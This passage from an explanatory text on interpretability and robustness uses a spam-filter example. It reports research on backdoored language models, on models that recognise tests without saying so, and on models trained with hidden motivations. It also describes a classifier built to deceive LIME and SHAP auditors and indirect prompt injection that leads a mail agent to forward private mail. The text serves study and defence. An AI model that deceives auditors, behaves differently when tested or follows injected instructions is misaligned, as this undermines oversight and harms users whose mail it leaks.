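Finally, the error must come from a group of examples that the provider can identify and whose effect the rest of the data does not reproduce. The group can be large, as with the 30,000 pairs in OLMo 2. The accountant's case may well meet this condition. To test it, the provider can correct the labels on the few hundred reported invoices, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from correcting nothing and from removing an equal number of random messages. If the invoice gets through after the correction, the provider has explained the error and fixed it.

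Tracing is less likely to help with the charity's newsletter. The filter may be treating it as spam because thousands of correctly labelled advertisements use the same layout and the same appeals to act now. Influence functions would return a long list of these advertisements, each with a tiny influence score, and deleting them would let real spam through. To correct the error, an engineer would have to find out what the filter detects in the newsletter and how that affects its spam score.

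## What can be learned by inspecting a model's internals?

Suppose the email provider now uses a neural network built on a small language model, and the charity's newsletter still goes to junk. An engineer suspects that the network counts requests for money as a sign of spam. No parameter is labelled "asks for money", so she has to look for that information in the activations and then find out whether it affects the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, stresses that finding information in the activations does not guarantee being able to tell whether it affects the output.

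### Fitting a probe

The engineer collects 1,000 messages that ask for money and 1,000 that do not. She runs each one through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe predicts the property from that list:

$$\hat y=g(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $g$ turns the total into a probability, and training sets $w$ and $b$ so that the predictions match her labels. The network's parameters stay fixed. A method that needs less compute skips this training and sets $w$ to the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. Either way, she tests the probe on new messages, and she can repeat this at every layer to see where the information is easiest to read.

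A flexible enough probe can learn patterns that have little to do with the network. One check is to give each sender a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe scores 94% on requests for money and 58% on the random labels, the 36-point difference, called selectivity, is better evidence than the 94% alone. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works. They cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a network with random parameters appear to implement an algorithm of the researcher's choice.

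Even when a simple and selective probe succeeds, the network may not use the information that the probe detects. For example, a spam filter might have a layer with only two activations. The first, $a_1$, is high for messages that ask for money, and the second, $a_2$, is high for messages laid out like a bulk mailing. The later layers compute the spam score as $2a_2$. A probe could identify every request for money from $a_1$, yet changing $a_1$ would not change the score. Real networks can also carry information left over from earlier processing that the later layers ignore. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that the probe cannot read.

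A probe can be good at detecting a backdoor while explaining little about it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a backdoor, which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. None of the pairs contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. When given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many different directions would have separated the two groups.

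### Testing a suspected cause

To find out whether the network uses the information, the engineer has to change the activations and watch the output. One method, amnesic probing, deletes whatever lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Suppose the newsletter's activations in the two-number layer are $(3,1)$, which gives a score of 2. Deleting the first direction leaves $(0,1)$ and doesn't change the score. Deleting the second, which represents layout, leaves $(3,0)$ and lowers the score to 0, so the layout was responsible for the score.

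This is harder with real mail, where many requests for money arrive in bulk mailings. A probe based on group averages might then find the direction $(1,1)$, which mixes the two properties. Deleting that direction turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$ and the score into $-2$, so the engineer would wrongly conclude that requests for money affect the score. She could also wrongly conclude that a property has no effect, because if the network stores the same information in two places, deleting one copy may change nothing.

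Activation patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the effect. The engineer copies the part of the activation along the probe's direction from a message that asks for money to the same place in a message that does not. If the second message's score rises, the network uses something in that direction. Steering is simpler. She adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, giving $h+\alpha v$, and looks for the predicted change. Arditi and colleagues used a direction of this kind to make language models refuse more or fewer requests, and Goodfire's test on OLMo 2 worked the same way.

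Intervening on a direction gives the best evidence that it affects the output, but shows only part of the mechanism. Large networks often process the same information along several paths, and Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the whole mechanism.

### Decomposing activations with a sparse autoencoder

A probe detects only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. Researchers can instead examine the network's neurons, the units that each produce one activation, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions.

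A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate those directions. It converts an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat h=W_2f+b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature strengths:

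$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The penalty favours the smallest total feature strength when an activation can be rebuilt in more than one way. Suppose two neurons store three features with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The activation $(1.2,1.6)$ could be the first two features with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or the third feature alone with strength 2. Both rebuild it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training favours the single feature. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs on which each feature is strongest and labels it, for example as "appeals on behalf of animals".

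The engineer could look through the newsletter's strongest features for a cause she had not thought of. She could also compare last month's filter with this month's and look for features that have appeared or grown. By 2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. But training a sparse autoencoder twice can produce different features, some concepts are missing, and a feature that helps to rebuild an activation may not affect the model's output. When she compares the two filters, an old feature can also look new because retraining has rotated its direction. Barez and colleagues advise treating such findings as hypotheses, which she would then test with the interventions above.

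Some researchers now doubt that the second network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that most neurons in much larger models are now understandable too, but offers this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, engineers could study a network's own neurons and avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces.

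### Translating activations into text

Several tools turn a language model's activations into words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an activation from a middle layer, which shows what word the model would predict if it stopped there. Patchscopes inserts the activation into a different prompt, for instance a list that repeats each word, and lets the model complete the pattern. The model was not trained to do this, and the unfamiliar input can distort the result.

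*LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. The correct answers in its training data are known because they come from the prompts that produced the activations, such as an instruction to reply with a sense of "triumphant hubris". However, the trained model may reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then answer as any reader of the prompt could. Barez and colleagues report that such shortcuts are severe and widespread in existing tools.

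Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that needs no known answers. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both train to reduce the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the description and $\mathrm{AR}$ is the copy that rebuilds the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the full paper, measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right. An initial round of training on text summaries reaches 0.3–0.4, and the finished systems reach 0.6–0.8.

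A description can score well and still be false, because the objective does not directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one description by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The couplet then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time.

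The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, the description of a passage about a dynasty might include a king who does not appear in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. An engineer can check claims about the input by rereading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

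In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised the situation as a test in 16% of cases, although it never mentioned this in its written output. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can observe the true rate, but the measured rate also fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test inputs more realistic, as would be expected if the descriptions reflect something real.

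### An audit without the training data

The most direct comparison between inspecting internals and tracing data comes from an auditing game, in which an auditor, in this case an AI agent, investigates a model and wins by finding its hidden motivation. Anthropic used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a single hidden motivation. This motivation produced dozens of odd habits, including adding chocolate to every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions.

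Auditors had won earlier versions of the game using interpretability tools, but the tools had worked by leading them to the training data that caused the habits. In the 2026 test, the auditors could not see that data, and Anthropic trained the natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders only on generic text. Auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

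The result below 3% suggests that access to data explains much of the earlier success. The tools had helped auditors search the data, and without it most of the tools were nearly useless. Translating activations into text raised the success rate more than fourfold, so internals can reveal a planted motivation on their own. Even so, auditors failed in at least 85% of attempts. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. It was probably easier than many real cases in at least one respect, since the motivation left dozens of visible symptoms.

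When an investigator has access to both a model's internals and its training data, the internals can show where in the data to look. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations and found that descriptions of the model's internals mentioned the foreign language well before the model began writing in it. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The question mentioned vodka, but the model still switched to Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions led the team to a fault in the training data, where somebody had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A search for Russian text would also have returned every legitimate Russian conversation,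 but the descriptions narrowed the search to English questions with foreign-language answers.

### Tracing a feature to its training data

The search from internals to data can also be automated. Ordinary influence functions start from a particular output, so they tend to return training examples that share words with it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a direction in activation space instead. Let $v$ be the direction for "bulk-mail layout" and $a(x)$ the activations for the newsletter $x$. The quantity of interest is now $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$, and the effect of giving training message $z$ more weight is

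$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the earlier influence formula, with the gradient of $f_v$ in place of the gradient of the test loss. A large positive value means the message strengthened the network's response to bulk layout in the newsletter.

Kowal and colleagues show that two methods requiring much less compute roughly approximate this formula. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, and then dropping the terms that describe how activations depend on parameters, leaves $v\cdot\nabla_aL$, the overlap between the direction and the gradient at that layer. That gradient roughly tracks the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model would have given anyway. The first method, projection difference, measures this difference along $v$. The second, vector filter, ignores the model's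 own answer and measures only how strongly the training example activates $v$.

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures leave out the work of estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

To test the rankings, the team fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. Another language model then scored how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced evil answers more reliably than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. The fast methods did well on opinions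 and medical advice, which resembled the test questions, but vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics. Before training, the model's activations for faulty mathematics have little in common with those for evil answers, so they don't predict that training on it will produce such answers.

Concept Influence also gave more useful explanations than ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues studied a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge, and grouped the training examples that each method identified as influential by their sparse autoencoder features. The groups from ordinary influence functions related to legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched incidental wording in the answer, while those from Concept Influence related to criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

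Results on real data were encouraging but modest. Fine-tuning a model on the OpenAssistant collection of human conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3, on a scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. There was little harm to remove, and the equal instruction-following scores suggest that most of the data was redundant for teaching the model to follow instructions.

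Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace a component of the network instead of a direction. They study induction heads, small parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". Their version of the influence formula uses only the head's parameters and replaces the test loss with a measure of how well the head continues these patterns.

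The researchers tested the method on four Pythia models with between 14 million and 160 million parameters, during the period of training when the heads form. Leaving out the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating those samples sped it up. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples had no such effect. The influential samples were often close to junk, such as repetitive XML, LaTeX code and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". The researchers had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the heads' scores by 10–16% in all four models. In the largest model, it worked better than text based on that model's own influential samples, which raised the score by 2.6%.

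Mechanistic Data Attribution therefore finds data that affects how quickly a component develops, not a set of examples that the component needs to develop at all. The models trained with deletions eventually reached scores similar to the others', and the heads continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the samples during one stretch. The OLMo studies found the same redundancy. The method also counts only direct effects on the chosen component, so it misses training examples that act through earlier parts of the network. Chen and colleagues applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain these to check the results.

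### Building explanations in

All the tools described so far explain networks that were not designed to be explained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) regard this as the basic problem. A probe shows that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and a sparse feature can reconstruct an activation without playing any part in the computation. Their company, Guide Labs, trained the language model Steerling-8B to use labelled concepts from the start.

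Just before the final step, Steerling-8B expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts. The score for each possible next word is then also a sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i c_i\,(e_i\cdot W_y)+r\cdot W_y$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $e_i$ is its direction, $W_y$ holds the final weights for word $y$, and $r$ is the remainder that the named concepts don't capture. If a spam filter built this way gave the newsletter a score of 4, the engineer might see that 2.5 came from "bulk-mail layout", 0.5 from "donation appeal" and 1 from the remainder. Setting the strength of "bulk-mail layout" to zero would lower the score by exactly 2.5, so she would know that the model uses it.

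The sum is exact, but it covers only the last step. It doesn't show how the earlier layers, which hold most of the parameters, classified the newsletter as having a bulk layout. A concept's label may also be wrong or too broad, and the remainder has no label.

Training requires data labelled with concepts, and producing the labels is a large part of the work. Guide Labs built a system that reduced hundreds of millions of free-form tags to about 33,000 concepts and used them to annotate more than a trillion tokens. The extra module takes up 4% of the model's parameters. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to interpretability and how much to less training. Guide Labs provided better evidence by training smaller models with and without concepts,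 over a thousandfold range of compute. The concepts reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant with scale, while the measures of interpretability improved.

So far, though, the most capable models do not work this way, so anyone who wants to understand one has to use later explanations. Barez and colleagues accept most of the criticisms of probes but conclude that a probe can still suggest a hypothesis, which an intervention can then test. The refusal direction and the rabbit couplet show that some later explanations pass such tests. An explanation that has passed one is reasonable evidence about the part of the model and the inputs that researchers tested. Untested explanations deserve much less trust, however convincing they sound.

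The large laboratories have also lowered their ambitions. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific practical problems, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on December 3. The team had long tried to explain fully how a network's parts produce its behaviour, but this has proved difficult. It now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text in some of its monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

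### When to look inside

Inspecting a model's internals is more useful than searching its training data when that data is missing, withheld or too large to search. An email provider that has deleted its old mail can still run a newsletter through the network and test what changes the score. An outside auditor who receives a model's parameters without its data can do the same. A pretrained language model's data may be public but too large to search in full. Probes and interventions require only the model and a few thousand suitable inputs.

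Inspecting a model's internals also helps when no small group of training examples caused the error, as with the charity's newsletter. By intervening on the activations, the provider could find that the newsletter's bulk-mail layout accounts for most of its spam score. The provider could then tell the charity to change its template, or add genuine newsletters with that layout to the training data. For the accountant's invoices, the same inspection might show that the filter reacts to invoice numbers, but the provider would still need the training records to discover that users had reported real invoices as spam.

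## Does a model that resists altered inputs become easier to explain?

Once the charity learns that the filter counts bulk-mail layout as a sign of spam, it can change its template, but a spammer who learned this would do the same. Engineers can train a model to withstand such changes, and image models trained this way often become easier to interpret. Whether a spam filter would too depends partly on why small changes fool a model.

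### How small changes add up

Suppose a filter measures 1,000 features of each message, such as how often certain words appear, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 and adds up the results. A total above 0 means spam. If a spammer can lower every feature by 0.1, the total falls by $1{,}000\times0.01\times0.1=1$. A spam message with a total of 0.5 then drops to −0.5 and reaches the inbox, although each feature contributed only 0.001 to the change.

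Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the total typically changes by only about 0.03, so a filter can pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. To attack a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in place of the weights. The gradient shows which way to move each input number to raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, brings the result back within the allowed limit and repeats.

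*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar set-up to prove that resisting such attacks can reduce accuracy. Its imaginary data have one strong feature, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature varies widely around an average that is slightly above zero for one class and slightly below it for the other. If there are 1,000 weak features and each averages about 0.095 above or below zero, together they identify the class more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.19 can make the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. A classifier that relies on them then gets less than 1% of cases right, while one that uses only the strong feature still gets 95%.

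In this example, no classifier can be highly accurate on both ordinary and attacked data. In most attacked cases, the strong feature indicates the correct class and the weak features indicate the wrong one. Ordinary cases in which the strong feature happens to be wrong look the same. A classifier that gets these ordinary cases right must follow the weak features, so it gets those attacked cases wrong. An accuracy of 99% on ordinary data therefore implies at most 19% under attack, however much training data there is.

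### Adversarial training and its price

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst versions of its examples that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example. Training alternates between the two steps.

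For a linear filter, the inner step needs no search. Let $y$ be +1 for spam and −1 for other mail, and let $r$ be the most that any feature can change. The margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ measures how far a message lies on the correct side of the cut-off, and the worst possible change reduces it to

$$y(w\cdot x+b)-r\sum_i|w_i|$$

Adversarial training penalises the total size of the weights, which tends to push the weights of weak features to zero. A filter that uses 50 words is easier to explain than one that uses 1,000, so in this simple case robustness and explainability increase together.

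The same expression gives a certificate. In the opening example the sum of the weights is 10 and $r$ is 0.1, so no allowed change can flip the verdict on a spam message with a total of 1.2. For a deep network, the inner search may miss the worst change, so surviving an attack is evidence of robustness but not proof. Tsipras and colleagues note that researchers later broke many proposed defences. Certified robustness, as Duddu and colleagues define it, gives an upper bound on the loss for every change within the stated limit, including changes nobody has tried. It does not cover a spammer who goes beyond that limit, for instance by rewriting the whole message.

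Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss in ordinary accuracy for 186 robust image models on a public leaderboard. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

| Images and allowed change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost |
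|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

For about half of the comparisons, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, but Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples. It also takes longer than ordinary training and, as Duddu and colleagues note, leaves the model more exposed to membership inference.

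### Clearer gradients

Robust image models seem to offer better explanations. A saliency map plots the gradient to show how strongly each pixel affects the loss or the score. Tsipras and colleagues found that the maps of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other recognisable parts of the image. They also altered images heavily until the network's classification changed. The results often looked like members of the new class when the network was robust, but like noisy copies of the originals when it was ordinary. They called these experiments exploratory, and they presented example images as evidence without testing whether people could use the maps.

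The penalty on weights helps to explain why the maps are cleaner. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar implicit penalty for neural networks, which leaves fewer pixels with large gradients. However, a cleaner map can still highlight the wrong things.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to expect models that resist altered inputs to rely more on patterns people can see. They argued that ordinary models rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see and an attacker can easily reverse. To test this, they made a tiny change to each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". A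 new model trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a second version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, and accuracy was still 43.7% even though the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class.

The new models could have learned this only from the tiny changes, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in normal images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that if a model uses such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For example, a spam filter might rely on thousands of faint regularities in spacing and punctuation. A faithful explanation would list them all and mean nothing to the charity, while a short one about "promotional tone" would leave out most of what affected the score. Adversarial training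 could make a faithful and meaningful explanation possible by reducing the filter's reliance on these regularities.

### Bugs and superposition

Later work suggests that fragile features explain only some adversarial images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared each attacked model with four copies trained from different random starting points. If an altered image also fooled the copies, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data. If it fooled only the original, the attack had used a flaw peculiar to that training run, which they call an adversarial bug. Random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of images made to fool only one model, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label.

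Weak attacks on ordinary models used many bugs, and stronger ones mostly used fragile features. Adversarial training protected against both. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss, protected specifically against bugs. So a model can gain some robustness without switching to features that people recognise, and in that case there is no reason to expect its explanations to improve.

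Crawford and colleagues also weakened one of the original arguments. Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust model uses, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their model classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile features.

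A different explanation starts from superposition. In the earlier example, two neurons stored three features in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. An input that activates the first two features at strength 0.5 gives the activation $(0.5,0.5)$. A later layer that measures the third feature along $(0.6,0.8)$ gets $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.8=0.7$, although that feature is absent. An attacker can exploit this interference by slightly activating many features that overlap with the target feature.

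If attacks exploit the overlap between features, known as superposition, a network that resists them should have less overlap and be easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features interfered about twice as much in an ordinary network as in a robust one. This would also explain why robust networks are less accurate, because a network with less overlap has room for fewer features.

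The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody can directly measure or control superposition in them, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as a substitute. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for robust versions of ResNet18, an image network, than for the ordinary version. This fits the theory, although adversarial training might make activations simpler for some other reason. Either way, the result is useful to an engineer who wants to inspect a model with a sparse autoencoder.

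Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlap between class directions to predict which attacks should work. In toy networks with a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In an image network that had to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions, an attack's predicted side effects on other classes had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual ones. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

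Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that a model can be vulnerable without it. For example, the linear filter at the start of this section is easy to attack even though each of its features has its own weight and none overlap. If Cammarata is right that modern networks contain much less superposition than researchers believed, interference may explain few attacks on them. Fragile features, bugs and interference probably all contribute to vulnerability, and how much robust training improves an explanation will depend on which of them it removes.

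### Where robust models and people disagree

A robust model may have cleaner saliency maps without dividing the world into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the models disagreed, such as a picture that one classified as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgements per picture. On pictures made to target it, each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

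The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. When two models disagree about a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches a person's answer, so the average over the four models had to be 50%. The experiment did show that none of the four reliably agreed with people. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17 models, greater robustness was not associated with closer agreement.

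Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary models, which might have done worse. They cite an earlier experiment on simpler images in which people tended to agree with robust models over ordinary ones. Robustness may therefore bring a model closer to human judgement but still leave a large gap. Adversarial training constrains a model's behaviour only within a small distance of the training images, and the generated pictures were further away than that.

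The case is weaker still for text, such as the emails a spam filter classifies. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, reviews evidence that robust features often match patterns people recognise in images but not in other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. One likely reason is that tiny changes to pixels rarely alter what a picture shows, so training a model to ignore them moves it towards human vision. Small changes to the wording of an email can alter its meaning, so a filter trained to ignore them could be worse at detecting spam.

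### When the explanation is the target

An attacker may want to change the explanation without changing the decision. Suppose part of a filter's score is the larger of two numbers, one for urgent language and one for requests for payment. If they are 0.80 and 0.79, that part is 0.80, and the gradient attributes it entirely to urgent language. A slight rewording that makes them 0.79 and 0.80 leaves the score the same, but the gradient now attributes that part entirely to the request for payment.

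In work from 2019 that Cresswell cites, Ghorbani and colleagues searched for and found changes to images that moved real networks' saliency maps elsewhere without changing their predictions. A person comparing the maps from before and after such a change would think the network had used different parts of the picture.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues attacked two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple linear model to the results. For the charity's newsletter, it might delete words at random and measure which deletions lower the spam score. SHAP divides the score among the features by estimating the average effect of adding each one to different combinations of the others. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, which often don't look like real ones.

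Slack and colleagues built a classifier that based its decisions about real people on a sensitive attribute such as race, but detected artificial records and judged those by an irrelevant feature. LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificial records, could then report the irrelevant feature as the reason for a decision that really depended on race. A dishonest email provider could use the same trick to block mail that mentions a competitor while the explanations gave the layout as the reason.

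The first attack comes from an outsider who alters an input, and the second from the model's owner, who deceives an auditor. Adversarial training offers no protection against the second because the owner controls the training. An auditor would do better to compare decisions on real messages that differ mainly in whether they mention the competitor, or to examine the model's internals.

Explanations can also be unreliable without an attack. Slack and colleagues reported in 2021, again according to Cresswell, that LIME's ranking of features can change considerably depending on which random copies it makes and how many. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and steadier under random noise, but could make them less stable by a measure that compares changes in the map with changes in the model's output. Smoothing the network's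 intermediate activations during training restored much of the lost stability, and study participants rated the resulting explanations more sufficient and trustworthy.

Steadiness under random noise is weak evidence of safety from attack, as the linear filter showed, and people's trust in an explanation does not make it correct. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that methods for stabilising explanations do not guarantee that the model uses the right features. It proposes rewarding the model during training for explanations that match the features it should use. For a spam filter, someone would first have to decide what those features are.

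### Malware detectors and mail-reading agents

A malware detector classifies programs as harmful or harmless from features such as the functions they call and the text they contain. Attackers can change a file as much as they like, as long as the program still runs and does its damage, so a guarantee against small changes covers the wrong set of changes. Adding content is especially easy because the program doesn't have to use it. Suppose a linear detector flags any program that scores above 4, and a malicious program scores 6. If harmless-looking items each have a weight of −0.1, adding 30 of them lowers the score to 3, below the threshold.

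An analyst who read the weights could spot this weakness before an attacker did. One remedy is to forbid negative weights, so that added content can never lower the total. The detector then resists every attack that only adds content, and its explanations become simpler because every item on the list is a reason for suspicion. It loses some accuracy because it can no longer count evidence that a program is harmless. A spam filter that counted words under the same rule would resist added paragraphs of ordinary office text, but spammers could still evade it by misspelling words such as "pills".

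Attackers adapt, so explanations of past detections go out of date. The features used to detect last month's malware include some that attackers can easily drop, such as a file name, and some that they need, such as the code that encrypts a victim's files. An explanation helps the analyst tell the two apart and build the next detector on features that are hard to change. If attackers can see the explanations, they too can tell which features to drop first.

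A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a mailbox or sending a reply. If an email provider offers its users an agent, an attacker can send them a message containing instructions for the agent, such as to forward private mail. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker writes the whole message, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original. The model receives the message in the same stream of text as the user's request.

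After an incident, the provider can rerun the agent several times with and without the suspect message. If the agent tries to forward mail only when the message is present, the provider has found the cause. The agent's account of its reasons is weaker evidence, because the attacker's text can influence that too. A probe might detect from the activations that the agent is following instructions in a document, and could stop the agent before it acts. But a probe is a classifier, and an attacker who can test messages against it may find one it misses.

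The provider therefore also needs limits that do not depend on detecting the attack. If software outside the model requires the user's approval before any mail goes to a new address, a hidden instruction cannot cause mail to be sent there unnoticed, even if the probe misses the instruction. The probe still helps the provider find messages that contain such instructions. The provider will probably add those messages to its training data, which lets attackers write some of that data.

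## What changes when the training data cannot be trusted?

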